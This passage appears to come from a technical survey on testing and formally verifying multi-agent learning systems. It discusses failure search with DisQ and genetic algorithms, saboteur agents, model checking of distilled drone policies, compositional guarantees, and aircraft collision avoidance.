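A third way for a manager to influence agents is to choose how much each one learns about past behaviour. In *Instigating Cooperation among LLM Agents using Adaptive Information Modulation*, Chen, Ilami and colleagues (2024) had 20 copies of a language model, Llama 3, play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. Averaged over 20 steps, the agents cooperated 88% of the time under the learned manager, and 62% of the time when they always saw only the last move in each pairing. Adding the long-run cooperation rates of the agent and its neighbours as a group raised the 62% to 76%, but adding the long-run rates of the two players in each pairing cut it to 11%. More information can evidently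 make cooperation collapse, perhaps because agents stop forgiving partners with a poor record.

These averages come from only ten rounds per method, although the gaps between methods are wide. The agents' sensitivity to wording is a bigger worry. They consistently defected on their opening moves, but cooperated about half the time when one sentence was added to their instructions. The manager, like the Open RAN scheduler, may therefore need retraining after an update. *Adaptive Information Modulation* (Chen, Ilami and colleagues, 2026), the later journal version of the study, describes the game as an abstract model of the governance problem.

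### Late orders and refusals

The firefighting coordinator receives accurate, up-to-date readings of the fire, the weather and every aircraft's position. In a real fire, smoke, radio delays and faulty sensors would make some of these readings wrong or out of date. A delay of one step in delivering an order uses up more than a third of an electric aircraft's 27 minutes in the air. The manager of communication links is closer to real conditions because it receives only aggregate information from what the agents can observe. But all of these managers were tested only in simulation, whereas the learned speed limits on Interstate 24 were moved from a simulator to a real road.

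A more basic omission is that no agent ever refuses an assignment. Every aircraft accepts its tactic, and every agent in the prisoner's dilemma accepts its links. Chen and Heydari warn that people may refuse a manager with too much authority, but no agent in their experiment could. An agency that owns seaplanes might well keep two back to protect its own district. Testers could measure the effect of such refusals without retraining, by running the finished coordinator while one or two aircraft ignore its orders and counting how many more fires escape.

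A harder test would have the manager and its agents learn at the same time, which none of these experiments did. The agents in the prisoner's dilemma change their behaviour, unlike those in the firefighting experiment, but they follow a fixed copying rule that was the same in training and testing. If each owner's agents kept learning from their own rewards, they might discover which behaviour earns them better links or easier tactics, and adapt to the manager while it adapted to them.

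## Searching for situations in which a trained team fails

In the tests of the firefighting coordinator, the fires started at random points. Random starts can give a fair estimate of how often a trained team fails, but they find rare failures slowly. If one start in 10,000 leads to a collision, a tester needs 10,000 runs on average to see one. *Search-based testing* uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next starting situations, so that a larger share of runs fail.

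### Breeding worse situations

A common search method is the *genetic algorithm*, which imitates natural selection. Gross and colleagues applied one to small simulated teams that had finished training:

1. Generate 200 starting situations at random. Each is a list of numbers giving the agents' positions.
2. Run the team from each start and record its total reward.
3. Keep the two starts with the lowest rewards as parents.
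4. Create 200 new starts. Each takes every number from one parent or the other, and each number has a one-in-ten chance of a small random change.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out. A budget of 1,000 runs allows five generations.

The search ranks starting situations by reward because a pass alone doesn't show how close the team came to failing. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses the total reward to guide the search and a separate test oracle to decide whether each run failed.

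A genetic algorithm helps only if starting situations similar to a bad one also tend to be bad. In Gross and colleagues' experiments, the algorithm controlled the agents' positions, but the simulator randomized the rest of the starting situation each time. In a two-agent task, the positions explained only 7% of the variation in reward, so a low reward was often due to chance. With six agents on the same task, the genetic algorithm found failures no more often than random testing did.

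Testers should always compare a guided search with random testing. *MDPFuzz* is a tool for *fuzzing*, or feeding a program large numbers of automatically generated inputs. Its main feature is that it steers the search towards sequences of states that earlier tests have not covered. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) repeated the original experiments, added a random baseline and recommended against using this guidance.

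A search for the worst starting conditions may find ones that almost never occur in service, so some testers of aircraft collision avoidance systems search for the most likely failure instead.

### Agents that expect different results

Simulations of large teams can be slow, so it would help to know which starting states are worth simulating. Gross and colleagues propose a method called *DisQ*, short for "disagreeing Q-values". Agents with a shared reward all predict the same number, so if their predictions differ widely, at least one is probably wrong.

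Each agent's highest value estimate, Q_i^max, is the total reward it expects if it takes the action it rates best. DisQ adds up the differences between these estimates for every pair of agents:

D(s) = Σ |Q_i^max − Q_j^max|, over all pairs i < j

In the paper's example, one agent expects a total reward of 100 and the other expects 20, so D is 80. If a third agent expected 60, the three differences would be 80, 40 and 40, and D would be 160.

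DisQ first measures D at 25 starts and sets a threshold at the 90th percentile. It then runs the team only from starts where D exceeds the threshold. Checking a start takes one calculation per agent and no simulation. When DisQ is combined with a genetic algorithm, starts below the threshold get the worst possible score, so they don't become parents.

Gross and colleagues tried this in four simulated tasks:

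- In *Simple Spread*, two to six agents must cover an equal number of landmarks without colliding.
- In *Speaker Listener*, one agent knows the target landmark but cannot move, and it must direct another agent there.
- In *Coin Collector*, two agents gather coins on a grid.
- In *Knight Wizard Zombies*, a knight fights three zombies while a wizard heals the knight.

For each task, the researchers trained some teams with a separate network for each agent, which they call decentralised training, and others with one network shared by all the agents. Each testing method had a budget of 1,000 episodes, and they repeated every experiment 25 times. Starts that DisQ rejected still counted towards the budget.

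A run counted as a failure if its reward was in the lowest 5% of rewards from random testing of the same team. Random testing therefore has a failure rate of about 5%. The rate is slightly higher in some tasks because many runs have the same reward. The table shows the percentage of runs that failed under each method.

| Task and type of network | Random | Random with DisQ | Genetic | Genetic with DisQ |
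|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker Listener, separate | 5.0% | 11.4% | 10.8% | 22.7% |
| Simple Spread, 2 agents, separate | 5.0% | 8.5% | 15.0% | 20.3% |
| Simple Spread, 3 agents, separate | 5.0% | 8.4% | 13.0% | 11.7% |
| Simple Spread, 3 agents, shared | 5.0% | 3.4% | 20.7% | 5.9% |
| Simple Spread, 4 agents, shared | 5.0% | 7.0% | 27.2% | 26.4% |
| Knight Wizard Zombies, separate | 5.9% | 5.9% | 6.4% | 5.5% |

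The best result came from Speaker Listener with separate networks. Genetic search with DisQ found 1,008 failures in 4,444 runs, or one every 4.4 runs, while random testing found 1,250 in 25,000, or one every 20. Genetic search without DisQ found the most failures, 2,691, but it took 25,000 runs, or about nine per failure. DisQ is therefore useful when the number of runs is limited, but an ordinary genetic search may find more failures in total when many runs are practical.

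### Where DisQ fails

With three agents and a shared network, DisQ picked starting situations that led to failure less often than random ones. Its 4,026 runs included 138 failures, while random starts would have produced about 200. DisQ also reduced the genetic algorithm's failure rate from 20.7% to 5.9%.

Gross and colleagues do not explain this result, but poor value estimates are one possible cause. When they tested a two-agent team after a tenth of its training, DisQ chose failures only 2.7% of the time. However, fully trained teams of four and five agents with shared networks did not have this problem. A tester relying on DisQ alone would have had no warning that it was choosing the wrong starts.

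In Knight Wizard Zombies, DisQ made almost no difference. Gross and colleagues ran 5,000 random episodes with each type of network and checked for disagreement at every step. D never went above the threshold in 63% of the failures with separate networks and 85% of those with a shared network, so no method based on this signal could have picked out those runs.

Results were more promising for two-agent Simple Spread with separate networks. D was above the threshold at the start of 22% of the failures and rose above it later in another 60%. Checking D throughout each run would therefore catch many more failures, although testers would lose the advantage of skipping runs. It would also raise many false alarms, because D exceeded the threshold at some point in 38% of the successful runs. Only about 12% of the runs that set off an alarm would be failures.

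A more basic limitation is that DisQ compares the results agents expect, not the actions they choose, so it would miss two textbook coordination failures. The two drones that could each search either river bank both expect the full reward, so D is zero even if they are about to fly to different banks. D is also zero for two learners that have settled on the pair of actions worth 7 in the climbing game, because both expect 7.

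Agents can also disagree because they have different information. In Speaker Listener, only the speaker knows which landmark is the target, so the two agents may reasonably expect different rewards. DisQ is probably better at finding situations where one agent's reward estimate is wrong than ones where two agents' choices clash.

The method, DisQ, is also hard to use when different companies own the agents. Gross and colleagues designed it for developers testing their own systems, and it needs each agent's value estimates, which a vendor may not want to reveal. Policies trained with PPO, such as the firefighting coordinator and several of the learned Open RAN applications, produce action probabilities instead of value estimates. In a common multi-agent version of PPO, the agents share one value estimator, so comparing their estimates would reveal nothing. Gross and colleagues suggest that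 testers could train a substitute value estimator from an agent's observed behaviour, but consider this impractical.

Fuzzing is often easier to apply to other people's agents. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) notes that it usually needs little or no information about an agent's internal workings.

Agents with separate owners usually have separate rewards too. If one agent's reward is in euros and another's is in minutes saved, the difference between their estimates is meaningless. Gross and colleagues tested a milder version of this by giving each agent in two-agent Simple Spread a mixture of shared and individual rewards. DisQ's advantage shrank as the individual part grew, and practically disappeared once that part exceeded 90% of the reward.

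### What a low reward shows

All the failures in these experiments are runs with low rewards, which are not necessarily coordination failures. Some starts may have been too difficult for any team to do well. To see how closely low rewards matched visible coordination problems, Gross and colleagues ran 25,000 random episodes of each of two tasks with each type of network.

| Event | Type of network | Failed runs with the event | Other runs with the event |
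|---|---|---|---|
| Collision in two-agent Simple Spread | Shared | 22.1% | 15.9% |
| Collision in two-agent Simple Spread | Separate | 47.6% | 21.7% |
| Listener ends nearest the wrong landmark | Shared | 98.6% | 64.5% |
| Listener ends nearest the wrong landmark | Separate | 99.2% | 64.4% |

Collisions were more common in failed runs, but most failed runs had none. Most collisions happened in passing runs, because far more runs passed than failed. With separate networks, about 600 failed runs and 5,150 passing runs included a collision, so a tester who looked only at runs with low rewards would have missed about nine in ten of the runs with a collision.

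The reward setup may explain this. In Simple Spread, the shared part of the reward depends on how well the agents cover the landmarks, and the individual part penalises collisions. Gross and colleagues state that their rewards penalise collisions, but the average rewards in their main experiments match those they report for agents trained on the shared part alone. The scores therefore probably did not count collisions.

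The Speaker Listener results raise a bigger concern, because the teams had apparently learned almost nothing about communicating. Across all the runs, the listener ended nearest a wrong landmark about 66% of the time. The standard version of the task has three landmarks, so a listener that ignored the speaker and chose one at random would be wrong 67% of the time. The oracle still passed 95% of the runs, because it set its threshold from each team's own results. DisQ's best result therefore came from a team that would have failed a simple check of whether it could do the task.

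Testers have several better options:

- They can use an explicit requirement. Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, count a run as a failure only if the agent breaks its task specification, for example by crashing, falling over or missing its goal.
- They can make a situation easier. Mazouni and colleagues describe earlier research in which a policy has a bug if it solves a problem but fails an easier version of the same problem. This needs no reward threshold.
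- They can measure *regret*, which is how much worse the team did than a better policy would have done from the same start. A hopeless start then no longer counts against the team. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) used regret to search for mistakes by TiZero, a strong team of agents that plays simulated football. The search found situations in which TiZero finished its attacks poorly or misunderstood the offside rule.

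None of these methods distinguishes a clash between agents from one agent's poor performance. Testers could do so by rerunning a starting situation in which the team failed, each time replacing a different agent with a capable one that adapts to its partners. If two drones have chosen different banks, replacing either should solve the problem, but if one drone flies badly, only replacing that drone will help. This test requires a simulator and a good substitute for each agent, which separate owners may not have.

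### Slips, bad data, saboteurs and unequal rewards

DisQ changes only where the agents start. Other methods interfere with the agents or look for a different kind of failure. *Enhancing multi-agent system testing with diversity-guided exploration and adaptive critical state exploitation* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents *MASTest*, which changes agents' actions at critical moments. *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou and Liu, 2023) presents *RTCA*, which disturbs what a few important agents observe. *Learning and Testing Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Phan, Gabor and colleagues, 2020) replaces some of the agents with saboteurs. *FairTest* (Wang and Xie, 2026) searches for runs in which some agents do much worse than others.

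| Method | What it varies | What counts as a failure | What it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASTest | Actions at critical moments | The team fails its task | 71–300% more kinds of failure than earlier methods in a navigation task, and 50–500% more in the game StarCraft II |
| RTCA | Observations of a few critical agents | Cooperation breaks down | Disturbing a small, well-chosen group of agents can ruin the team's cooperation |
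| Faulty teammates | Which agents are saboteurs | A normal agent does not finish its work | With the most effective saboteurs, 67% of normal agents did not finish in teams of four and 71% in teams of eight |
| FairTest | Agents' positions and speeds partway through a run | Agents' rewards are very unequal | About 1,127 unequal runs in a navigation task, compared with 84 for random testing |

MASTest searches for many failures and for different kinds of failure, measuring variety in the behavior of both individual agents and the whole team. Variety matters because a genetic algorithm creates new starting situations from those in which the team did worst, so it can easily find the same crash hundreds of times. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their counts do not show how many different problems DisQ found.

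Mazouni and colleagues search for varied faults by dividing a single agent's possible behaviours into a grid. In each cell, the search keeps only the starting situation that led to the lowest reward, so repeats of one crash cannot displace other kinds of failure. The method found more varied faults without a larger testing budget.

Bartlett and colleagues also worked with single agents. They grouped failed runs by the path the agent took and counted each group as one kind of failure. Compared with an earlier tool that looked only for likely failures, a search for failures that were both likely and varied found up to 83% more kinds with a self-driving car and up to 40% more with a parking agent.

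The failures that MASTest finds include actions the policies did not choose. These failures show that the team cannot recover from one member's mistake, but the team might never make that mistake by itself. They are still useful for testing a system of systems, because a faulty component or a new release could cause the same action.

RTCA has a similar limitation. It searches for the agents whose mistakes would harm the team most and for their most damaging actions, then alters those agents' observations to induce those actions. This is closer to a deliberate attack than to an ordinary sensor fault. The results could still help owners decide which agents most need backup sensors.

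### When equal rewards matter

Wang and Xie measure inequality with Jain's fairness index. For N agents with total rewards x₁ to x_N, the index is

J = (x₁ + … + x_N)² / [N (x₁² + … + x_N²)]

Jain's fairness index equals 1 when all the agents receive the same reward and 1/N when one agent receives all of it. If three agents receive 5, 5 and 0, the index is 100/150, or about 0.67. Wang and Xie used 0.67 as the failure threshold in a foraging task and 0.80 in navigation and pursuit tasks.

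FairTest combines a genetic search with a model that predicts which runs will be unequal. Most of its advantage over random testing comes from the model. In the pursuit task, random testing found 883 unequal runs, the genetic search without the model's predictions found 1,046, and the search that used the predictions to screen its candidates found 4,523.

FairTest probably ran more episodes than random testing, though. Each method had a budget of 18,000 episodes, but Wang and Xie report an average of 20,592 failures for FairTest in the foraging task, so its budget evidently left some episodes out. They also describe generating 7,500 random episodes in each of three rounds to provide candidates for the search. If the budget excluded these 22,500 episodes, then for the same number of runs FairTest would find about six times as many failures as random testing in the navigation task, rather than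 13 times as many, and about twice as many in foraging, rather than 4.4 times.

An unequal result is not necessarily a coordination failure. In the maintenance study, even the near-optimal plan for the parallel system let two components fail. The index also doesn't measure how large the rewards are. Rewards of 3, 1 and 2 give the same score as 6, 2 and 4, and a team whose members all do equally badly gets a perfect score.

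Inequality matters more in a system of systems than in a team with one owner. A company has good reason to leave if its robots stand idle while other companies' robots do all the profitable work, even when the fleet as a whole performs well. Testers could use FairTest to look for this problem, but they would also need to test how well the system does its job.

A testing method that works well for one kind of failure may work poorly for another, so the choice of oracle can also change which method looks best. Wang and Xie used their fairness oracle with MASTest, which was designed to find teams that fail their task. MASTest found an average of one unequal run in one version of the navigation task and more than 4,000 in foraging, though the foraging count varied enormously between repetitions.

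### Faulty teammates

Phan and colleagues tested what happens when some members of a team work against the others. In their simulated factory, four or eight agents carry items along conveyor belts between 25 machines. Each agent has four jobs to complete before leaving through an exit, and a run lasts at most 50 steps. Two agents can share a location only at certain hubs, so they have to avoid blocking each other.

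For each normal agent, the researchers trained a saboteur that could replace it. The normal agents learned to maximise the team's reward, and the saboteurs learned to minimise it, often by standing in the others' way. In each training run, a random selection of up to three-quarters of the agents were saboteurs. This taught the saboteurs to disrupt many different teams instead of exploiting the weaknesses of one.

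To test a trained team, Phan and colleagues replaced some of its members with saboteurs from a separate training run and measured how many of the remaining agents finished their work. They tested 50 pairs of teams and saboteurs for each combination of training methods and ran 100 episodes with each pair. Trained saboteurs generally exposed weaknesses better than replacements that acted at random.

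The failure rates of 67% and 71% overstate the harm the saboteurs did, because some of the teams performed poorly even without them. One of the training methods produced eight-agent teams in which no agent finished its work even without saboteurs. Testers should compare each team's results with and without saboteurs to measure the harm they do.

Training with saboteurs made teams more resilient, but it could also make agents worse at working with ordinary partners. Agents that had trained in teams where three-quarters of the members were saboteurs finished less often when paired with agents trained only to cooperate. Phan and colleagues think the agents trained with saboteurs had become too cautious because they could not tell a helpful teammate from a saboteur. An owner who trains an agent this way should therefore run ordinary cross-play tests too.

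This method suits a system of systems better than DisQ does. The saboteurs need no access to the other agents' internal workings, and testers can reuse them after an owner releases an update. Testers would usually have to rerun a genetic search, because the worst starting states for the old release may not be the worst for the new one. But the saboteurs need a simulator that can run all the owners' agents together. They are also a harsher test than most real faults, since a broken robot does not normally try to block its neighbours.

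Phan and colleagues describe a team that passes many such tests as resilient, not correct. Showing that it is correct would take a proof.

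## Proving properties of learned robot teams

To prove something about a robot team, engineers first need a mathematical model of it. A program called a *model checker* can then go through every situation the model allows, whereas a search for failures only samples them. Suppose two delivery robots face each other across a doorway wide enough for one. Each robot is either waiting, in the doorway, or through it, so the pair has nine possible states. The model checker starts with both robots waiting, follows every move their policies allow, and records each new state until it finds no more. If it never reaches the state with both robots in the doorway, they cannot collide there in the model. A *probabilistic* model checker also uses the probability of each move, so it can calculate the chance of a collision without running any trials.

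### Too many states and too many inputs

If one robot has |S| possible states, a team of N robots has |S|^N, because any state of one robot can occur with any state of the others. A drone on a grid of 20 by 20 cells has 400 positions. Five drones have about 10 trillion combinations of positions, and seven have about 1.6 million trillion, not counting their speeds or messages.

Model checking requires knowing which action a policy takes in each state, but a neural network's inputs are often continuous measurements, whose possible values can't all be listed. *Neural-network verification* therefore checks whole ranges of inputs at once. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot with an obstacle straight ahead. The verifier checks whether any sensor reading within a small error of that situation could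 make the network drive the robot forward.

Exact verifiers either find such a reading or prove that none exists. But the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the network. A faster approach calculates the lowest and highest value each artificial neuron can take, layer by layer. This approach never passes an unsafe network, but it can fail to verify a safe one.

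Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, show why with a network of three neurons. Its two inputs, x₁ and x₂, lie between 0 and 1. The first neuron outputs x₂ − x₁, or 0 if that is negative, and the second outputs x₁ + x₂. The third has a memory. At each step it adds the first neuron's output to its own previous value and subtracts the second's, and its new value is the result, or 0 if that is negative.

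The difference is never larger than the sum, so the remembered value stays at 0. The fast approach bounds the two separately, with the difference as high as 1 and the sum as low as 0, so its upper bound on the remembered value rises by 1 at each step and reaches 3 after three steps. It therefore cannot prove that the value is at most 2 after three steps, but an exact approach can.

Most verifiers check one decision at a time. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can pass such a check at every step and still fail, because small errors add up over a long run.

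### Drones copied into decision trees

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, avoid checking the networks directly by checking simpler copies of them. Their study, accepted at the robotics conference IROS, has teams of three, five or seven simulated drones capture three fixed targets on a 20-by-20 grid. Each drone sees targets up to two cells away and sends one of 128 possible messages to drones within eight cells. A mission ends when the team has captured every target, or after 200 steps. The procedure has four stages:

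1. Describe each decision with 50 features, such as the distance to the nearest target and the messages received.
2. Train a *decision tree* to copy each drone's network. The tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the features and ends in an action. The researchers used 100,000 recorded decisions, and the trees for five-drone teams had about 1,800 questions each.
3. Translate the trees into a model for PRISM, a probabilistic model checker.
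4. Check 18 requirements, dividing the team into pairs to check for collisions.

On new decisions, the five-drone trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9% of the time. Agreement fell to 78.2% when the trees used the drones' raw observations instead of the designed features. It was also lower, at about 85%, for two kinds of policy that send continuous signals instead of numbered messages. An owner who wants to prove properties of a policy may therefore have to plan for this before training it.

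Five of the 18 requirements concern safety, six concern progress and seven concern cooperation. The five-drone trees met 16 of them, including all five safety requirements. The table compares six of the results with simulations of the original networks.

| What happens during a mission | Required probability | Trees, calculated | Networks, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones collide | At most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
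| A drone crosses the boundary | At most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Drones always keep their distance | At least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| The team captures at least one target | At least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| The team captures all three targets | At least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Drones make a coordinated capture | At least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |

The trees failed to capture all three targets often enough and failed a requirement that drones take on different roles. Farooq and Iqbal separately report a task success rate of 73.8% for the policies, which is hard to reconcile with 48.2% unless the higher figure counts some partial captures. The collision limit is also loose, because at 0.3% per mission, a fleet flying 1,000 missions a day would have collisions on about three.

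### What the proof covers

PRISM calculates its figures from the trees, so applying them to the networks requires knowing what happens when a tree and its network disagree. At a disagreement rate of 2.1%, this happens about four times in 200 steps, and any of those disagreements could affect the outcome.

Farooq and Iqbal prove that the networks' chance of a safety failure is at most the trees' chance plus the number of steps times the disagreement rate. For collisions, this bound is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2. They acknowledge that it gives no information, since a probability can't exceed 1. The bound would guarantee the 1% collision limit only if the trees disagreed with the networks on no more than about one decision in 29,000.

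The evidence about the networks therefore comes from 10,000 simulated missions. The networks did slightly better than the trees on all six measures. The simulations run the actual networks and are good evidence by themselves that the collision rate is below 1%. The trees are useful because engineers can read them and recalculate the results for new starting positions. Those results would still need to be compared with the networks, because the trees may copy them less well in unfamiliar situations.

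Even the result for the trees depends on measurements. A collision involves two drones, so Farooq and Iqbal calculate the probability for each pair and add the results. Five drones form 10 pairs and seven form 21. If the pair probabilities are correct, their sum is at least the true probability of a collision in the team. But each drone also reacts to drones outside the pair. They represent those other drones with statistics from 1,000 simulated runs, so a rare reaction could be missing.

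The approximation worked well for three drones, the only team small enough to check as a whole. Adding the pairs' collision probabilities gave 0.12%, and checking the whole team gave 0.10%. For seven drones, Farooq and Iqbal allow for an error of 0.08 percentage points per pair, which comes to 1.68 points over 21 pairs. That allowance alone exceeds the 1% limit, although they write that the total would still be well below it.

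The model also seems too small. The paper reports about 160,000 reachable states for a pair of drones, but two drones that can start anywhere on the grid already have 400 × 400, or 160,000, combinations of starting positions. Different speeds, messages or times would add more states, so PRISM may have checked a simpler model than the one the paper describes.

Checking took 52 minutes for five drones and nearly four hours for seven. Adding up the risk for each pair also becomes less useful as teams grow. Ten drones form 45 pairs, and at 0.03% per pair the total would be 1.35%, so the team would fail the 1% limit even if its true collision rate were below that limit.

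### Two robots at a doorway

Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, check each agent separately instead of checking pairs. They define a cooperative team as behaving correctly if every agent meets its own requirement, and they measure how badly a team does by the score of its worst agent. Each agent's check is independent of the others, so the work grows only in proportion to the size of the team.

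Under this definition, a team can count as correct even if it never completes its task. Suppose each of the two robots at the doorway is required never to enter while the other might, and both policies always yield. The team meets the definition because each robot is safe in every state, but neither robot ever gets through.

Adding "get through eventually" to each robot's requirement does not solve the problem, because whether one robot can get through safely depends on what the other does. A policy that always goes first would pass a test with a partner that yields, and a policy that always waits for the other robot to go would pass with a partner that goes first. But if both robots use the first policy, they collide, and if both use the second, they wait forever.

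Marzari and Marchesini's own multi-agent test avoids this difficulty because the researchers decided in advance what each agent should do. Two agents have to push a box together, and each must choose "push" when it stands in front of the box. The agents have memory, so an agent with the same view can act differently depending on what happened before. The method samples possible memories, uses a trained classifier to discard those that could not arise in practice, and counts how often the agent fails to choose "push".

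The worst agent's estimated failure rate was about 1.2% on a 10-by-10 grid and 1.7% on a 20-by-20 grid. These are statistical estimates rather than proofs. At 99% confidence, the errors could be as large as 1.8 and 2.1 percentage points, so the true rates could be zero or more than twice the estimates. The team fails more often than its worst agent if both agents must push and they fail in different situations.

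Checking each robot separately is enough when the robots' individual requirements together logically imply the team's requirement. Some team requirements are easy to divide among the robots, while others can't be divided until the robots' owners reach an agreement.

| Team requirement | Can owners check their robots separately? |
|---|---|
| Every robot stays inside the site | Yes, because the team complies if each robot does |
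| No two robots collide | Only with agreed rules, such as separate zones |
| Total power stays within a budget | Only if each robot has a fixed share, which wastes any power it leaves unused |
| The robots cover every landmark | Only if someone assigns the landmarks, and each robot can reach its own without depending on the others |
| Radio links connect all the robots | Not in general, because the links depend on everyone's position |
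| Some robot gets through the doorway | Only if the robots agree who goes first, and the one with priority actually goes |

Marzari and colleagues' survey lists the general question, when agent-by-agent checks are enough to guarantee the safety of a team, as still open.

### Temporal logic for agents with memory

A requirement such as "some robot gets through" applies to a whole run, not a single decision. *Temporal logic* lets engineers state it precisely, using operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". For the doorway, the safety requirement is "always, at most one robot is in the doorway", and the progress requirement is "eventually, at least one robot is through". Two robots that always yield to each other meet the safety requirement but not the progress requirement.

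Hosseini and colleagues check requirements of this kind for teams of agents with memory. They analyze the networks directly, so nothing is lost in distillation. The results hold for every starting position in a given range and every way the environment could respond.

To disprove an "eventually" requirement, their program looks for a *lasso*, a run that returns to an earlier state without having reached the goal and can therefore repeat forever. The yielding robots produce a very short lasso, because after one step both are still waiting and the state is the same. To prove an "always" requirement, the program looks for an *invariant*, a set of acceptable states that includes every possible starting state and that the system can never leave.

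When there is no limit on how long the system runs, the problem is undecidable, so no program can give an answer for every system. Some cases are still easy. Hosseini and colleagues proved in under 12 seconds that one learned policy would keep a simulated pole balanced forever, but that system had only one agent.

Their multi-agent test was much smaller than Farooq and Iqbal's. It used two or four agents in Simple Spread, the landmark-covering task that Gross and colleagues also used. Each agent had two memory layers of eight units, and the requirements had time limits of up to nine steps. Running time grew almost exponentially with that limit, so a 200-step mission is far beyond what the method can handle.

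Both requirements also concerned only the first agent. One was that it reaches a landmark and stays there, and the other was that it keeps returning to a landmark. Proving them does not establish whether the team covers all the landmarks or avoids collisions, although the logic can express both. The proofs also depend on a simplified version of the environment's physics that replaces curves with straight-line pieces.

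### Guarantees passed from part to part

*Compositional verification* proves properties of each part of a system and combines the results, which avoids checking the whole system at once. In Neary, Samyal and colleagues' *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (2023), each part has *entry conditions*, *exit conditions* and a time limit. From any of its entry conditions, the part is guaranteed to reach an exit condition in time with at least a stated probability. If the exit conditions of one part always satisfy the entry conditions of the next, the probabilities along a fixed route can be multiplied.

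Neary and colleagues tried this in a labyrinth, with a separate learned policy for each stretch of the route. Together, the policies had to have a 95% chance of reaching the goal. The shortest route needed four policies, one of which had to achieve a 97% success rate at crossing a room containing lava. That policy had reached only 88% after its full training budget. The program then switched to a longer route that used five other policies. Each needed a 99% success rate, for an overall chance of 0.99⁵, or about 95%.

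The proof that the probabilities combine is sound, but the researchers estimated each success rate from 300 runs. By the 3/n rule, even 300 runs without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 1%, which is barely enough for the five-policy route. The policies also run one after another, so they never have to react to each other.

Parts that run at the same time need *assume-guarantee reasoning*, in which each part guarantees its own behaviour on the assumption that its neighbours meet their guarantees. *Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the main problem with this reasoning using nine traffic lights. Suppose each light guarantees a queue of at most 20 cars as long as the neighbouring lights do the same. If all nine queues are longer than that from the start, every assumption is false, so no light has violated its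 guarantee even though the whole network is jammed.

The argument does work if every queue starts short and each light can keep its queue short for one more step whenever its neighbours' queues are short now, because no light can then be the first to fail. When each guarantee holds only with some probability, Kazemi and colleagues prove that multiplying the local probabilities gives a lower limit on the probability that the whole system succeeds. For nine lights with a 99% guarantee each, that limit is about 91%. They train each controller against the worst behaviour by its neighbours that the guarantees allow, but they measured the resulting success rates in simulation.

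In the same study, two robots had to swap ends of a small grid without colliding, a task closely related to the doorway problem. Each robot moved to its own left, passed the other and moved back. But the researchers had trained one policy and used its mirror image for the other robot, so if one moved to its left, the other would too. Robots trained separately by two owners could easily move to the same side of the grid and block each other.

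Owners can solve the doorway problem with a promise such as "B stays out until A is through". *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) arranges such promises in a chain, so that no two agents' promises depend on each other. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, allow mutual dependence but check all the promises together. Their program repeatedly discards states from which the agents could not be sure of keeping every promise, until there are none left to discard. If the starting state remains, each agent gets its own list of permitted actions, which the system enforces during operation.

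In three of their six test environments, the safety requirement could not be divided into independent rules for each agent without such promises. But the method covers only safety. B keeps its promise to stay out until A is through even if A never moves, so the proof does not rule out both robots waiting forever, and A has to be trained to go.

### When one owner retrains a part

Retraining any agent makes a proof that covers the whole team at once out of date. Hosseini and colleagues' proof would have to be redone from the start, because its equations include every agent's network. Farooq and Iqbal's method would need a new tree for the retrained drone and new statistics for the rest of the team, since the drone's changed behaviour may affect how the others fly. All the pairs would then need checking again, and the owner would have to let the testers record the new policy's decisions.

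Promises between agents limit how much has to be proved again after one agent is retrained. If the retrained agent still keeps its old promise under the same assumptions, the other agents' proofs remain valid and their owners don't have to do anything. If it doesn't, every guarantee that relied on the promise is lost, even though the other agents have not changed.

In one of Adalat and colleagues' examples, two robots stand on pressure plates to hold doors open while a third crosses. The third robot can enter safely because the others are guaranteed to stay on their plates until it reaches the goal. An owner might retrain one of the door-holders to do more useful work and raise its average reward, but if it now leaves its plate early, it can trap the robot that is crossing. The owner therefore needs to check after retraining that the guarantee still holds, as well as checking the reward.

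A retrained policy can cause failures even when it still meets its own requirements. Neary and colleagues' proof requires a success rate that holds from *every* entry condition, but their experiments tested each policy from randomly chosen ones. Suppose a policy succeeds 99% of the time on average but only 80% from one corner of its entry area. If the previous policy rarely finishes in that corner, the weakness has little effect. After retraining, the previous policy might finish there every time. It would still meet its exit conditions, but the next policy's success rate would drop to 80%.

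## Stress-testing collision avoidance between aircraft

Large passenger aircraft already carry collision-avoidance systems that exchange promises of this kind. When two aircraft are less than a minute from a possible collision, their systems must choose compatible manoeuvres, such as one climbing while the other descends, and the pilots have only seconds to respond. The aircraft may belong to different airlines and carry different equipment. Regulators have approved two such systems, TCAS and its successor ACAS X. Neither learns in flight, but both must coordinate with aircraft they have not encountered before, and their approval shows what thorough testing of interacting decision-makers involves.

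### How two aircraft agree on a manoeuvre

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) came into wide use in the mid-1990s. It projects the paths of both aircraft in straight lines and applies hand-written rules to choose a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to the pilot such as "descend at 1,500 feet per minute". *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that even small changes to these rules can have effects that are hard to predict, and that TCAS gives many unnecessary alerts in busy airspace.

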